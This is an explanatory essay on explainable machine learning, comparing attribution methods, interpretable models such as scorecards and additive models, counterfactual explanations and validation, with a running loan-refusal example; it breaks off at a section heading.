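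The researchers showed people conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, people described an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. Plain gradients consistently agreed with a smoothed version of themselves, and Integrated Gradients with the product of gradient and input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, and the second measures how much each feature contributed to the output. A practitioner who hasn't decided which of these to measure has no basis for choosing between the pairs.

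*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and letting the developer control how much disagreement remains. This would reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

There is also a mathematical limit on using attribution scores to work out what a model would do if one feature changed, which is a common use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a theorem about methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the reference group. Second, if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature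 must get the score it would get on its own.

The theorem also places conditions on the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary around the person's current value, and the reference group must include values outside that range. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near this person and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear formulas don't.

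A small change to the lender's model shows how the proof works. The applicant's debt score against the average applicant is 0.75, because her D is 4.5, the average is 3 and the log-odds rise by 0.5 per unit. In a second model, the log-odds rise by 1 between D = 3 and D = 4, then fall by 0.5 per unit, as could happen if the few past borrowers with very high debts had mostly repaid. The total change between 3 and 4.5 is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75 again, so the applicant gets the same probability and the same scores from both models. But if she cuts her debt ratio from 45% to 42%, her log-odds fall by 0.15 under the first model and rise by 0.15 under the second.

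Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any score and any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose a reader uses a rule to decide from the score whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. The rule's worst-case success rate on models where the output rises and its worst-case success rate on models where it falls add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested trained neural networks on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

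Another reply is that the theorem covers only one use of the scores. Under both models, the 0.75 still correctly measures how much debt contributed relative to the average applicant, but it is misleading when read as advice. The theorem is also compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view of faithfulness, because one can still ask which models and questions a method can handle. All the common methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes.

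*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated. But it also shows that scoring groups of features together can work. For the lender, that would mean one score for card debt and the debt ratio combined.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To advise the applicant on her debt, the lender can run its model at 44%, 43% and so on. This takes many more queries when there are many features. They calculate that checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels could take about 20,000 queries, even if the model's output never changes very abruptly.

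### Who can use a faithful explanation

The obvious objection to putting faithfulness first is that an accurate explanation doesn't protect people who can't understand it. Lago and colleagues pay close attention to faithfulness, but they also say that an explanation has value only if it is useful, and that only studies with medical professionals can show whether it is. They cite an experiment by Li Fuxin and colleagues in which people needed 140% more time with a detailed, graph-based explanation than with an ordinary heat map. The refused applicant would get little from a list of log-odds, and even less from the results of 20,000 queries.

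Defenders of faithfulness can answer that the full record is for auditors and experts, who have the time and training to use it. The applicant can get a short letter. An auditor can check that letter against the record, including for errors made when someone turned the numbers into words, but only if the record itself is true.

This answer works better for a biased model than for a mistake in one person's file. An auditor reviewing thousands of decisions may well find that a model treats one group unfairly, but couldn't tell from the lender's records that two missed payments belong to someone else. The applicant is most likely to notice the mistake, and she can do so only if she understands which facts about her the model used.

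## The view that only models people can read should be used

The refused applicant could find the mistake in her file herself if the lender showed her the whole calculation and she could follow it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks institutions that make high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can follow in this way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that the model should be its own explanation, so that the explanation leaves out none of the calculation. She gives no single definition of an interpretable model, because what people can read differs between fields. Usually it is a model with a restricted form, for example one that uses only a handful of features, or one in which more debt can never lower the predicted risk.

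### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, a lender could use it to make decisions and discard the original. Any imperfect imitation is wrong for some applicants, so if it matches the original for 90% of them, an applicant can't tell whether she is in the other 10%.

This argument works against explanations meant to copy a whole model, but many explanations are meant to do less. "Without the missed payments, we would have approved you" is exactly true of the lender's formula. It could also be exactly true of a neural network, and the lender could check it by running the network once. The statement is too incomplete to be used in place of the model. A perfect copy might also be unreadable, as a printout of a network's million weights would be. The argument therefore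 supports only the narrower conclusion that no account of an unreadable model can be complete, exact and readable at once, because that account would itself be a readable model that makes the same decisions.

Rudin also objects that a copy can match a model's answers while using different factors, such as card debt in place of the debt ratio when the two rise and fall together. She adds that partial explanations give a loan officer little help with facts from outside the database. If the officer learns that the two missed payments belong to someone else, she can correct the score by hand when the model is a short sum, but she can't adjust the output of a model she doesn't understand.

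Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries, roughly the number COMPAS requires, has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for the lender's three entries.

### A points card for the loan

The oldest readable models are scoring systems, in which a person adds up a few whole-number points and looks up the risk for the total. Rudin traces them to a 1928 model for parole decisions, and physicians have since written hundreds.

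The lender can make a small card from its formula by letting one point stand for 0.3 of log-odds. Dividing the weights by 0.3 gives 1.67 for debt, 2 for missed payments and −0.67 for years in the job, which round to 2, 2 and −1. The card counts debt only in full steps of ten percentage points, to keep the sum simple.

| | Points | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Each full ten percentage points of debt-to-income | +2 | +8 |
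| Each missed payment | +2 | +4 |
| Each year in the job | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 11 |

The log-odds of default are −3 plus 0.3 times the total, so the risk is 29% at 7 points, 35% at 8 and 57% at 11. The lender refuses anyone with 8 or more. The applicant has 11, so her estimated risk is close to the original 56%, and she can now see that she is four points above the highest accepted total. If she brings her debt ratio below 30%, she loses those four points and gets the loan.

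Under the original formula, a debt ratio of 29% would still have left her with a 37% risk and a refusal. She would have needed a ratio of about 23% to be approved. Rounding also changes the outcome for other people. Someone with a debt ratio of 20%, four missed payments and five years in the job has a 35% risk by the formula and 29% by the card, so only the card approves him. Someone with a ratio of 50%, no missed payments and two years in the job has a 29% risk by the formula and 35% by the card, so only the formula approves her. Because the card scores the ratio in steps, cutting it from 45% to 40% doesn't change the score, but cutting it to 39% lowers the score by two points.

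Rudin distinguishes between an interpretable model and an explained one. If the lender decides with the card, the card is an interpretable model, and the advice to get below 30% is correct. The same advice is wrong if the lender decides with the formula and sends out the card as an explanation.

A finer card, with one point for 0.1 of log-odds, would give 5, 6 and −2 and wouldn't round the weights at all, but the sums would be longer. Rudin warns that rounding a fitted formula tends to produce inaccurate cards. An algorithm called RiskSLIM instead searches for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

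average prediction error on past records + λ × number of features used

where λ sets how much accuracy its user will give up to drop a feature. One of its cards predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five lines, each worth one point up or down, and its totals run from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (95.3%).

### Rule lists and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. CORELS, another algorithm that Rudin describes, searches for the list with the best balance between errors and length. If the penalty for each rule, λ, is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

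CORELS produced a list of three rules from Florida court data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Doctors use similar lists in emergencies. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* covers torso injuries and limits each model to fewer than ten steps so that staff can work through it on the spot.

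Additive models keep more detail. They replace each weight with a curve:

log-odds = starting value + f(debt) + g(missed payments) + h(years in job)

The lender's formula is the special case in which all three curves are straight lines. To read such a model, a person finds her own value on each graph and adds up the heights of the curves at those points. Graphs like these would have shown the difference between the two loan models that gave the applicant identical SHAP scores, because the debt curve rises steadily in one and starts to fall past 40% in the other.

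Explainable boosting machines, a popular type of additive model, build the curve for each feature from many small decision trees. Many additive models also include surfaces for pairs of features, so that a high debt ratio can count for more when the applicant has also missed payments.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results, correcting the data and trying again improved the predictions far more.

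In criminal justice, Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms on the Florida data. In credit, she cites a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a special prize. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data, though she gives no figures and was a contestant.

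Medicine has comparable cases. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already used.

Broader comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets from fields including healthcare, criminal justice and finance. It compared them by AUC, which for loan default is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who defaults than to one who doesn't. The four best additive models were within 0.2% of each other on average, and additive models generally did as well as or better than two complex methods. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models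 with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. Across 68,500 runs, they found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither kind of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, although their lead had narrowed over time. But neural networks are a fairly weak benchmark for data in tables. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), large collections of decision trees generally outperform them on such data.

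*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with feature pairs to other methods, including tree methods such as LightGBM. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets, so it was competitive but not the best. For 40 of the datasets, the researchers also built test sets from regions that the models had never seen in training. On these, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, one of the strongest tree methods. That would matter to a lender whose customers change over time, but the researchers were testing their own model and created the gaps in the training data artificially.

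Readable models fall much further behind on some datasets than they do on average. In a comparison in *XNNTab* (2025), which used a scale from 0 to 1, logistic regression scored 0.70 on one dataset and XGBoost, another tree method, scored 0.72. On a different dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost scored 0.97. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93 on that dataset, so much of the gap came from choosing the wrong readable model. The right one is hard to know in advance. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, although explainable boosting machines had a slight edge.

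Rudin suspects that accurate readable models are common, though she doesn't claim to have proved it. Limited data often allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Having several equally good models can also be a problem for applicants, because the lender's card and formula might predict default equally well and still refuse different people. Someone refused by only one of them can read how that model reached its answer, but not why the lender chose it.

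Some critics start from cases where readable models are less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. Cinà and colleagues would try a simple model first and judge any loss of accuracy case by case. Finance professionals seem less flexible. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 of them and found that they treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions and saw little value in transparency without them.

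Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. The public could then at least see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

### Whether people can read readable models

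Even a model of a readable type can be too big to read. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, so an additive model that used them all would need 210 graphs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the graphs are often too jagged for anyone to check against what experts know. His alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or valley. In tests on six datasets, models with 15 of these surfaces were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pairs. Accuracy generally rose as he added surfaces, so the trade-off between accuracy and readability, which Rudin disputes when comparing readable models with complex ones, reappears among readable models.

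Even a small model can mislead a careful reader. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether a loan applicant's debt ratio is above 40%, then refuses anyone with two missed payments on either branch. An applicant with high debt and two missed payments would naturally take her debt as a reason for the refusal, but it made no difference. *No silver bullet* argues that interpretable models therefore need computed explanations too, with the redundant conditions removed. For trees and rule lists, software can compute these explanations quickly, and they are exactly true of the model, so this objection weakens Rudin's position less than it might seem to.

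A readable rule may also have a poor basis. *FlagGAM* (2026) warns that thresholds learned from data can reflect bias or measurement quirks, and that users shouldn't treat them as causal without checking. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children was easy to read, but students couldn't see the reason for it.

Experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, with 3,800 participants in all, challenge the view that only readable models should be used. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information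 to take in.

The experiments tested apartment buyers working alone, not auditors, and anyone with the time can check a lender's scorecard. The results still undermine the assumption that a professional who can see the calculation will catch its errors.

### Images, text and concept bottlenecks

A points card wouldn't work for pixels, because a single pixel means little by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a known sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The matches are part of the calculation, but the network doesn't show how it calculates similarity, so a viewer can't tell whether two throats matched in colour or in shape.

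Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, use named concepts as the intermediate steps in a prediction. For a photograph of a skin lesion, a network first gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list, such as "irregular border" or "several colours". A simple formula then calculates the risk of cancer from those scores alone. If a dermatologist sees that the border is smooth, she can correct that score, which lowers the calculated risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists the method among those that make image models easier to interpret without making them less accurate. However, someone must choose the concepts and label training images with them.

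The scores can carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose doctors in the training data tended to place a ruler beside lesions they found suspicious. "Ruler" isn't on the list of concepts, but a network trained to get the final diagnosis right can still use it. The network might score an irregular border at 0.80 without a ruler and at 0.95 with one. If the formula gives the border a weight of 4, the ruler adds 0.6 to the log-odds and makes the odds of cancer about 1.8 times as high. The dermatologist sees only a high score for "irregular border", which looks right.

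Developers can reduce leakage by training the concept scores separately from the diagnosis, or by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. In the example, both 0.80 and 0.95 would become "yes", so the ruler would have no effect. These changes may reduce accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something medically important. Developers can check for leakage by replacing the network's scores with an expert's labels. If the diagnoses get worse even though the concepts are correct, the formula was probably relying on leaked information.

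Free text poses the same difficulty, and no points card or rule list can replace a large language model with billions of weights. A lender could use a language model only to record whether an applicant's letter reports a recent job loss, then add that answer to its points card. If she were refused a loan, she could follow every step from the recorded answer to the refusal, but she couldn't see how the model got that answer from her letter.

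## The view that an explanation should be fitted to its reader

Even when a model is simple enough to read, someone has to find the part of the calculation that answers the reader's question. Researchers who want to fit explanations to their readers start with that question rather than with the model. Much of their case comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which reviews more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller criticizes most AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

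### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil. The same decision can have different true explanations for different foils. Suppose the refused applicant asks why the lender turned her down but approved her sister, who has the same debt ratio and has also been in her job for one year. The sister has no missed payments, so the answer is the applicant's missed payments. If the applicant asks instead about a colleague whose file differs from hers only in showing a debt ratio of 20%, the answer is her higher debt ratio.

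*Explainable AI* (2017) repeats an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that such questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why", because the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ, not everything that caused the outcome. The lender can therefore answer either question without setting out its formula, if it knows which comparison the applicant has in mind. A foil in conversation serves the same purpose as a reference point in an attribution score.

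Miller also finds that people expect one or two causes and almost never a complete list. Their choice of causes is biased by, among other things, how unusual a cause was, when it occurred and whether anyone could have controlled it. Someone explaining the refusal would probably mention the two missed payments, because applicants miss only 0.5 on average. They might leave out the one year in a job because it is unremarkable, although its attribution score against the average applicant is almost as high.

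People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Applicants like you have a 56% chance of default" is a poor answer unless something explains the 56%. This is a problem for a lender whose model has learned only correlations. The lender can truthfully say that the missed payments raised the applicant's risk score. Adding that missed payments push people into default through late fees would make the explanation more satisfying, but nothing in the model supports that claim.

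Finally, Miller treats explanation as social. The explainer chooses what to say according to what the listener seems to believe already, and the listener can ask again. The credit-limit experiment by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi gives this some support, since people who had practised with a chatbot got better at recognising what they couldn't learn from SHAP scores. The evidence for contrasts is weaker, as Ahn and colleagues found that laypeople did not generally prefer explanations that compared the person with someone else.

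Miller's review describes how people explain things to each other, including their biases, but it doesn't follow that a lender should explain its decisions the same way. A friend who mentions only one cause is usually just being brief, while a lender may have its own reasons for choosing which cause to mention.

### Leaving things out without misstating them

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose Explanatory AI, an approach that builds systems around the reader's understanding. It addresses why an output makes sense to the person who has to act on it, whereas methods such as SHAP address how the model arrived at that output. Explanatory AI would typically use a language model that can draw on professional knowledge, adjust its wording to the reader and answer follow-up questions.

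The researchers interviewed six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care, and also observed the nursing staff. The nurses wanted "systems that talk like a human being, not like a manual", and none asked how an algorithm worked. But many of their requests, such as help with wording their records or videos on how to apply a bandage, had little to do with explaining an AI decision. The interviews are better evidence of how nurses like to receive information than of whether they need a model's actual reasons.

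Explanatory AI allows an explanation to omit steps or minor factors as long as what remains is true of the model. The explanation may also simplify if it is marked as simplified and keeps whatever matters to the decision. It may never give a reason that the model doesn't support, however sensible that reason sounds. The higher the stakes, the less it may omit and the more strictly it must be checked.

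These rules apply when the system explains another model's output. When it explains medical knowledge in general, Meske and colleagues measure its accuracy against the medical sources instead. An explanation can match those sources and still misdescribe how a diagnostic model reached its answer, so a doctor would need to know which kind she is reading.

The lender's letters show that omission and misstatement can be hard to separate. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused your application because of your two missed payments." This passes the test, because the lender would have approved her without the missed payments. But people expect an explanation to mention whatever is relevant, so she may conclude that her debt is acceptable. If her debt ratio rises to 50% before the lender removes the missed payments from her file as an error, her risk will be 33% and the lender will refuse her again.

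Now suppose the letter gives the reason as "a debt ratio above 23%". With two missed payments and one year in her job, she would have needed a ratio of about 23% to be approved. But leaving out those conditions makes the reason look like a general rule, which is false, because the lender would approve someone with a ratio of 40%, no missed payments and one year in the job, whose risk is 23%.

In a third case, which Martens and colleagues imagine, a bank rejects a woman's application and gives her a true counterfactual, but doesn't mention that its model would have approved her if she had been a man. Meske and colleagues would require every explanation to include certain factors, but they leave the choice of those factors to experts in the field and the organisation that uses the system, which in this case is the bank.

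An auditor can therefore check whether the sentences in a letter are true of the model, but finding out what readers will conclude from them requires testing the letter on readers.

### Clear to people, unchecked against the model

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) described the conflict between faithfulness and comprehensibility as a dilemma. An explanation that is formally faithful to the model can mean nothing to people in the situation where they need it, while one that follows the way people think about the problem can be clear and persuasive but is not guaranteed to match what the model did.

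The researchers studied software that labels product reviews as real or fake. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes, then instructed ChatGPT to label reviews and explain the labels in similar terms. In one explanation, ChatGPT pointed out that a reviewer claimed to have bought the same item as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. For comparison, the researchers used a separate classifier that coloured the words most important to its decision.

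A group of 166 online shoppers compared the two kinds of explanation for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (the coloured words are much better) to +2 (the text is much better). On average, they rated the text better on all six measures, with scores from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

This is strong evidence of what people like, but the researchers did not measure whether the text was faithful, and their instructions to ChatGPT were not meant to reproduce the classifier's logic. Even so, participants rated whether the explanation made the AI's decision process more transparent, which they had no way of knowing. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and understanding were so closely correlated that they may reflect one general preference. Because ChatGPT had labelled all the test reviews correctly, no participant saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

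Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be persuasive but misleading, and propose "double accountability" to address this. Evaluators would check an explanation against the model and test whether people can use it to judge the case and contest a decision that the evidence doesn't support. For the loan, evaluators would do the first check by running the formula again without the missed payments. The applicant does the second when she compares the letter with her bank statements and finds that the missed payments aren't hers.

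### The nearest approval

Counterfactual explanations are the best-known attempt to satisfy both demands. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The person doesn't need to know how the model works, and the company can keep most of its model secret. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that the format fits Miller's account well, since it contrasts what happened with what didn't. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted this kind of "what if" information as one possible way to explain an automated credit assessment.

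To find a counterfactual, software searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file x′, and y′ is the output she wants, which for the loan is a risk of 30%. The squared term penalises altered files that miss this target, and the distance d penalises those that differ a lot from hers. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target, so the search favours the file most like hers among those that reach it.

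The result depends on how d measures distance, which requires someone to decide how many missed payments equal a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then add up the results. Suppose debt typically varies by ten percentage points, missed payments by half a payment and time in the job by four years. The table shows what each feature would have to be if the other two stayed the same.

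| | Now | Needed for approval | New risk | Change divided by typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 28% | 4.0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 23% | just under 30% | 2.2 |
| Years in job | 1 | 6.5 | just under 30% | 1.4 |

By this measure, the nearest approval is the one with 6.5 years in the job, which means waiting five and a half years. If the software skipped the division and used the formula's own units, the change in missed payments would be the smallest of the three (2, against 2.2 for debt and 5.5 for the job).

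Which counterfactual counts as nearest also depends on how the changes are combined. Wachter and colleagues add them up, which favours counterfactuals that alter few features. Adding up their squares instead favours small changes to every feature. The nearest approval would then have a debt ratio of 39%, 1.8 missed payments and 4.6 years in the job, which is impossible because missed payments come in whole numbers.

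Anyone with access to the model can check the three statements in the table by running it once for each. They are faithful in that narrow sense, but they leave out most of the model's logic. The applicant can't tell from them that one missed payment and a debt ratio of 35% would also have been enough. She doesn't see the weights, and a lender with a very different model could send the same three statements.

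Counterfactuals also need to use features that mean something to people. The nearest image that gets a different answer may differ from the original only by changes too small to see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and *Semantics and explanation* examines why the search for counterfactuals produces them in deep neural networks. Telling a viewer that slightly greener pixels would have turned "dog" into "cat" explains nothing, even if it is exactly true.

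### From a true statement to useful advice

Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, so someone has to choose which ones to give. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds, and they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest. According to Xuan and colleagues, an experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues found that several counterfactuals improved understanding and satisfaction. Slanting several counterfactuals is also harder than slanting one, although the bank could still leave out the one about being a man.

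The applicant can't undo missed payments or become younger. Wachter and colleagues say the choice of counterfactual should take account of what a person can change. FACE, a method by Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues, looks for counterfactuals that resemble people in the data and that someone could realistically reach from their current position. In the loan example, a search limited to changes the applicant can make soon would return only the debt ratio of 23%.

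But leaving out the features a person can't change is right only for advice. Someone who wants to contest a decision may need to hear about exactly those features. If a lender writes "With no missed payments, we would have approved you", the applicant can't undo payments she missed, but she can dispute the record if they were someone else's. Learning that a man would have got the loan doesn't help her qualify, but it is essential to a discrimination complaint. A lender that gives only achievable counterfactuals therefore serves one of the aims that Wachter and colleagues set out, helping people get a better decision in future, but neglects another, helping them contest the decision already made.

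A change in the input may also leave the real risk the same, as when the applicant pays off a credit card with a loan from her sister that the lender doesn't know about. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactuals describe what a model "believes", not what causes what in the world. In their example, someone trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. He would trust her less if she had another star sign, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

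In real life, changing one thing also changes others. Suppose the applicant moves to a better-paid job to lower her debt ratio. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she now needs a ratio of 19% instead of 23%. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effects of linked changes, such as income and career, together. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues go further and would recommend actions instead of target values, using a causal model to predict what else each action would change. That would fix the job example, but few lenders have a reliable causal model of their customers' lives.

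The lender may also replace its model before the applicant can act, and Wachter and colleagues promise advice based only on the current one. Suppose she needs a year to bring her ratio down to 23%, and by then the lender accepts only risks below 25%. With that ratio and two years in the job, her risk is about 26%, so she is refused even though she followed the letter's advice. The lender could build in a margin by advising 18%, which would bring her risk just below 25% under today's formula, but she might then pay off more debt than she needs to. It could instead promise to honour the 23% for a fixed period and bear the risk of the change.

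### When clear explanations mislead

The main criticism of fitting explanations to readers comes from Xuan and colleagues' study of disease-risk explanations, which found that the formats people understood best were also the ones they most often read too much into. The 200 participants, all based in the UK, each saw four explanations: a ranking of features by importance, a chart of how the prediction changed with two of the features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. Each explanation concerned a different disease and a different person, so participants couldn't combine what they learned.

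Participants judged two statements for each explanation, one that it could confirm or refute and one that it couldn't settle. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With the two-feature chart, 85% judged the answerable statement correctly. The ranking came next, and the counterfactual, at 53%, did little better than the model itself. But significantly fewer people recognised that the other statement couldn't be settled when they had the chart or the ranking than when they had the counterfactual.

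People who did well on statements that could be answered from the explanation were no better than others at spotting those that couldn't. Average confidence was only slightly lower for unanswerable statements (67, compared with 72 for answerable ones), although accuracy fell from 64% to below 40%. Participants were also more likely to misread explanations of the decision tree than explanations of the logistic regression, even though a tree looks simpler.

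The study's design may explain part of this. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average, and some may have been reluctant to pick it. Four formats, each with its own statements, are also too few to establish that clarity itself causes over-reading. Still, participants rated the more misleading formats as easier to understand, which is a serious problem for anyone who judges an explanation by how easily people follow it.

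Counterfactuals did best on limits, but the study offers only weak support for them. In one example, glucose of 150 and a body mass index of 29 would have meant low risk. To judge the answerable statement, participants had to infer that 160 and 35 would not have been enough, which follows only because the counterfactual gave the smallest sufficient change. About half managed this kind of reasoning. 61% claimed to know whether the two features named were the most important ones, which a counterfactual doesn't show. A loan applicant who made the same mistake would take "23% instead of 45%" to mean that debt was the main reason for her refusal. Participants also gave counterfactuals the lowest rating of the four formats for sufficient detail.

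### Stated limits and layers of detail

One reply is that whoever gives an explanation should also state its limits. The lender could add to its letter: "These figures assume that nothing else in your file changes and that we still use the same model. They do not show which factor mattered most." Xuan and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Any explanation leaves out far more than a letter could list, and nobody knows how well readers would apply the warnings.

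They prefer to combine explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a ranking of features, but they did not test this. In the later credit-limit study, seeing several types of explanation side by side did not reliably correct people's mistakes. Practice with a chatbot that pointed out the explanations' limitations when they mattered helped much more. A warning may work better when it responds to a particular misreading than when it appears at the foot of a letter.

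The other reply is to offer explanations in layers, so that readers can get as much detail as they need. Meske and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call progressive disclosure. The nurses they studied wanted only the conclusion when they were busy, but would accept longer explanations on quiet evening shifts.

For the loan, the top layer could be a short letter with the counterfactuals for missed payments and debt, the values in the applicant's file and the note on limits. A second layer could give her total, the cutoff, her attribution scores and the reference point for those scores. A third layer, for auditors, could give the full formula and the results of any faithfulness tests. Each layer would be a shorter version of the one below it, so an auditor could check the letter line by line against the formula.

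More layers do not necessarily make readers more careful. Meske and colleagues cite research by Papenkordt and colleagues in which numerical explanations helped people notice the AI's errors, while a combination of numbers and text increased their blind trust in it. Many applicants will also read only the letter, so it has to include the values in their file and the conditions attached to each counterfactual.

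## The view that decisions should be tested and justified, not explained

The proposals so far, including the layered letter, are all meant to tell people how the model reached its output. Some doctors, lawyers and philosophers doubt this is the right aim. Some of them want validation, which means testing whether a model works, both in trials and after an institution starts using it. Others want justification, which means asking whether good reasons support a decision, whatever caused the model's output. A lender could do one without the other, since it could use a thoroughly tested model to carry out an unfair policy, or have good reasons for refusing a loan even if nobody has tested its model.

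### Treatments nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for validation in 2019. He pointed out that medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong.

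London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, good test results matter more than a good explanation. If researchers can test a black-box model as they test a drug, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can understand it will misdiagnose patients unnecessarily.

The comparison with drugs is the weakest step because a model's accuracy, unlike aspirin's chemistry, can vary with a hospital's scanners, records and patients. To allow for this, London would limit each model to the tasks it has passed tests for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and recheck its accuracy as circumstances change. Cinà and colleagues object that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the user has to know how the machine can fail. They add that doctors'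 willingness to use unexplained treatments doesn't make the lack of an explanation desirable.

The argument also applies only where explanations make a model less accurate. Adding a SHAP chart to a finished model changes none of its predictions, and readable models often do as well as complex ones on tabular data. London is therefore right that regulators shouldn't demand explainability everywhere, but that is no reason to withhold a true explanation when providing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

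### False reassurance

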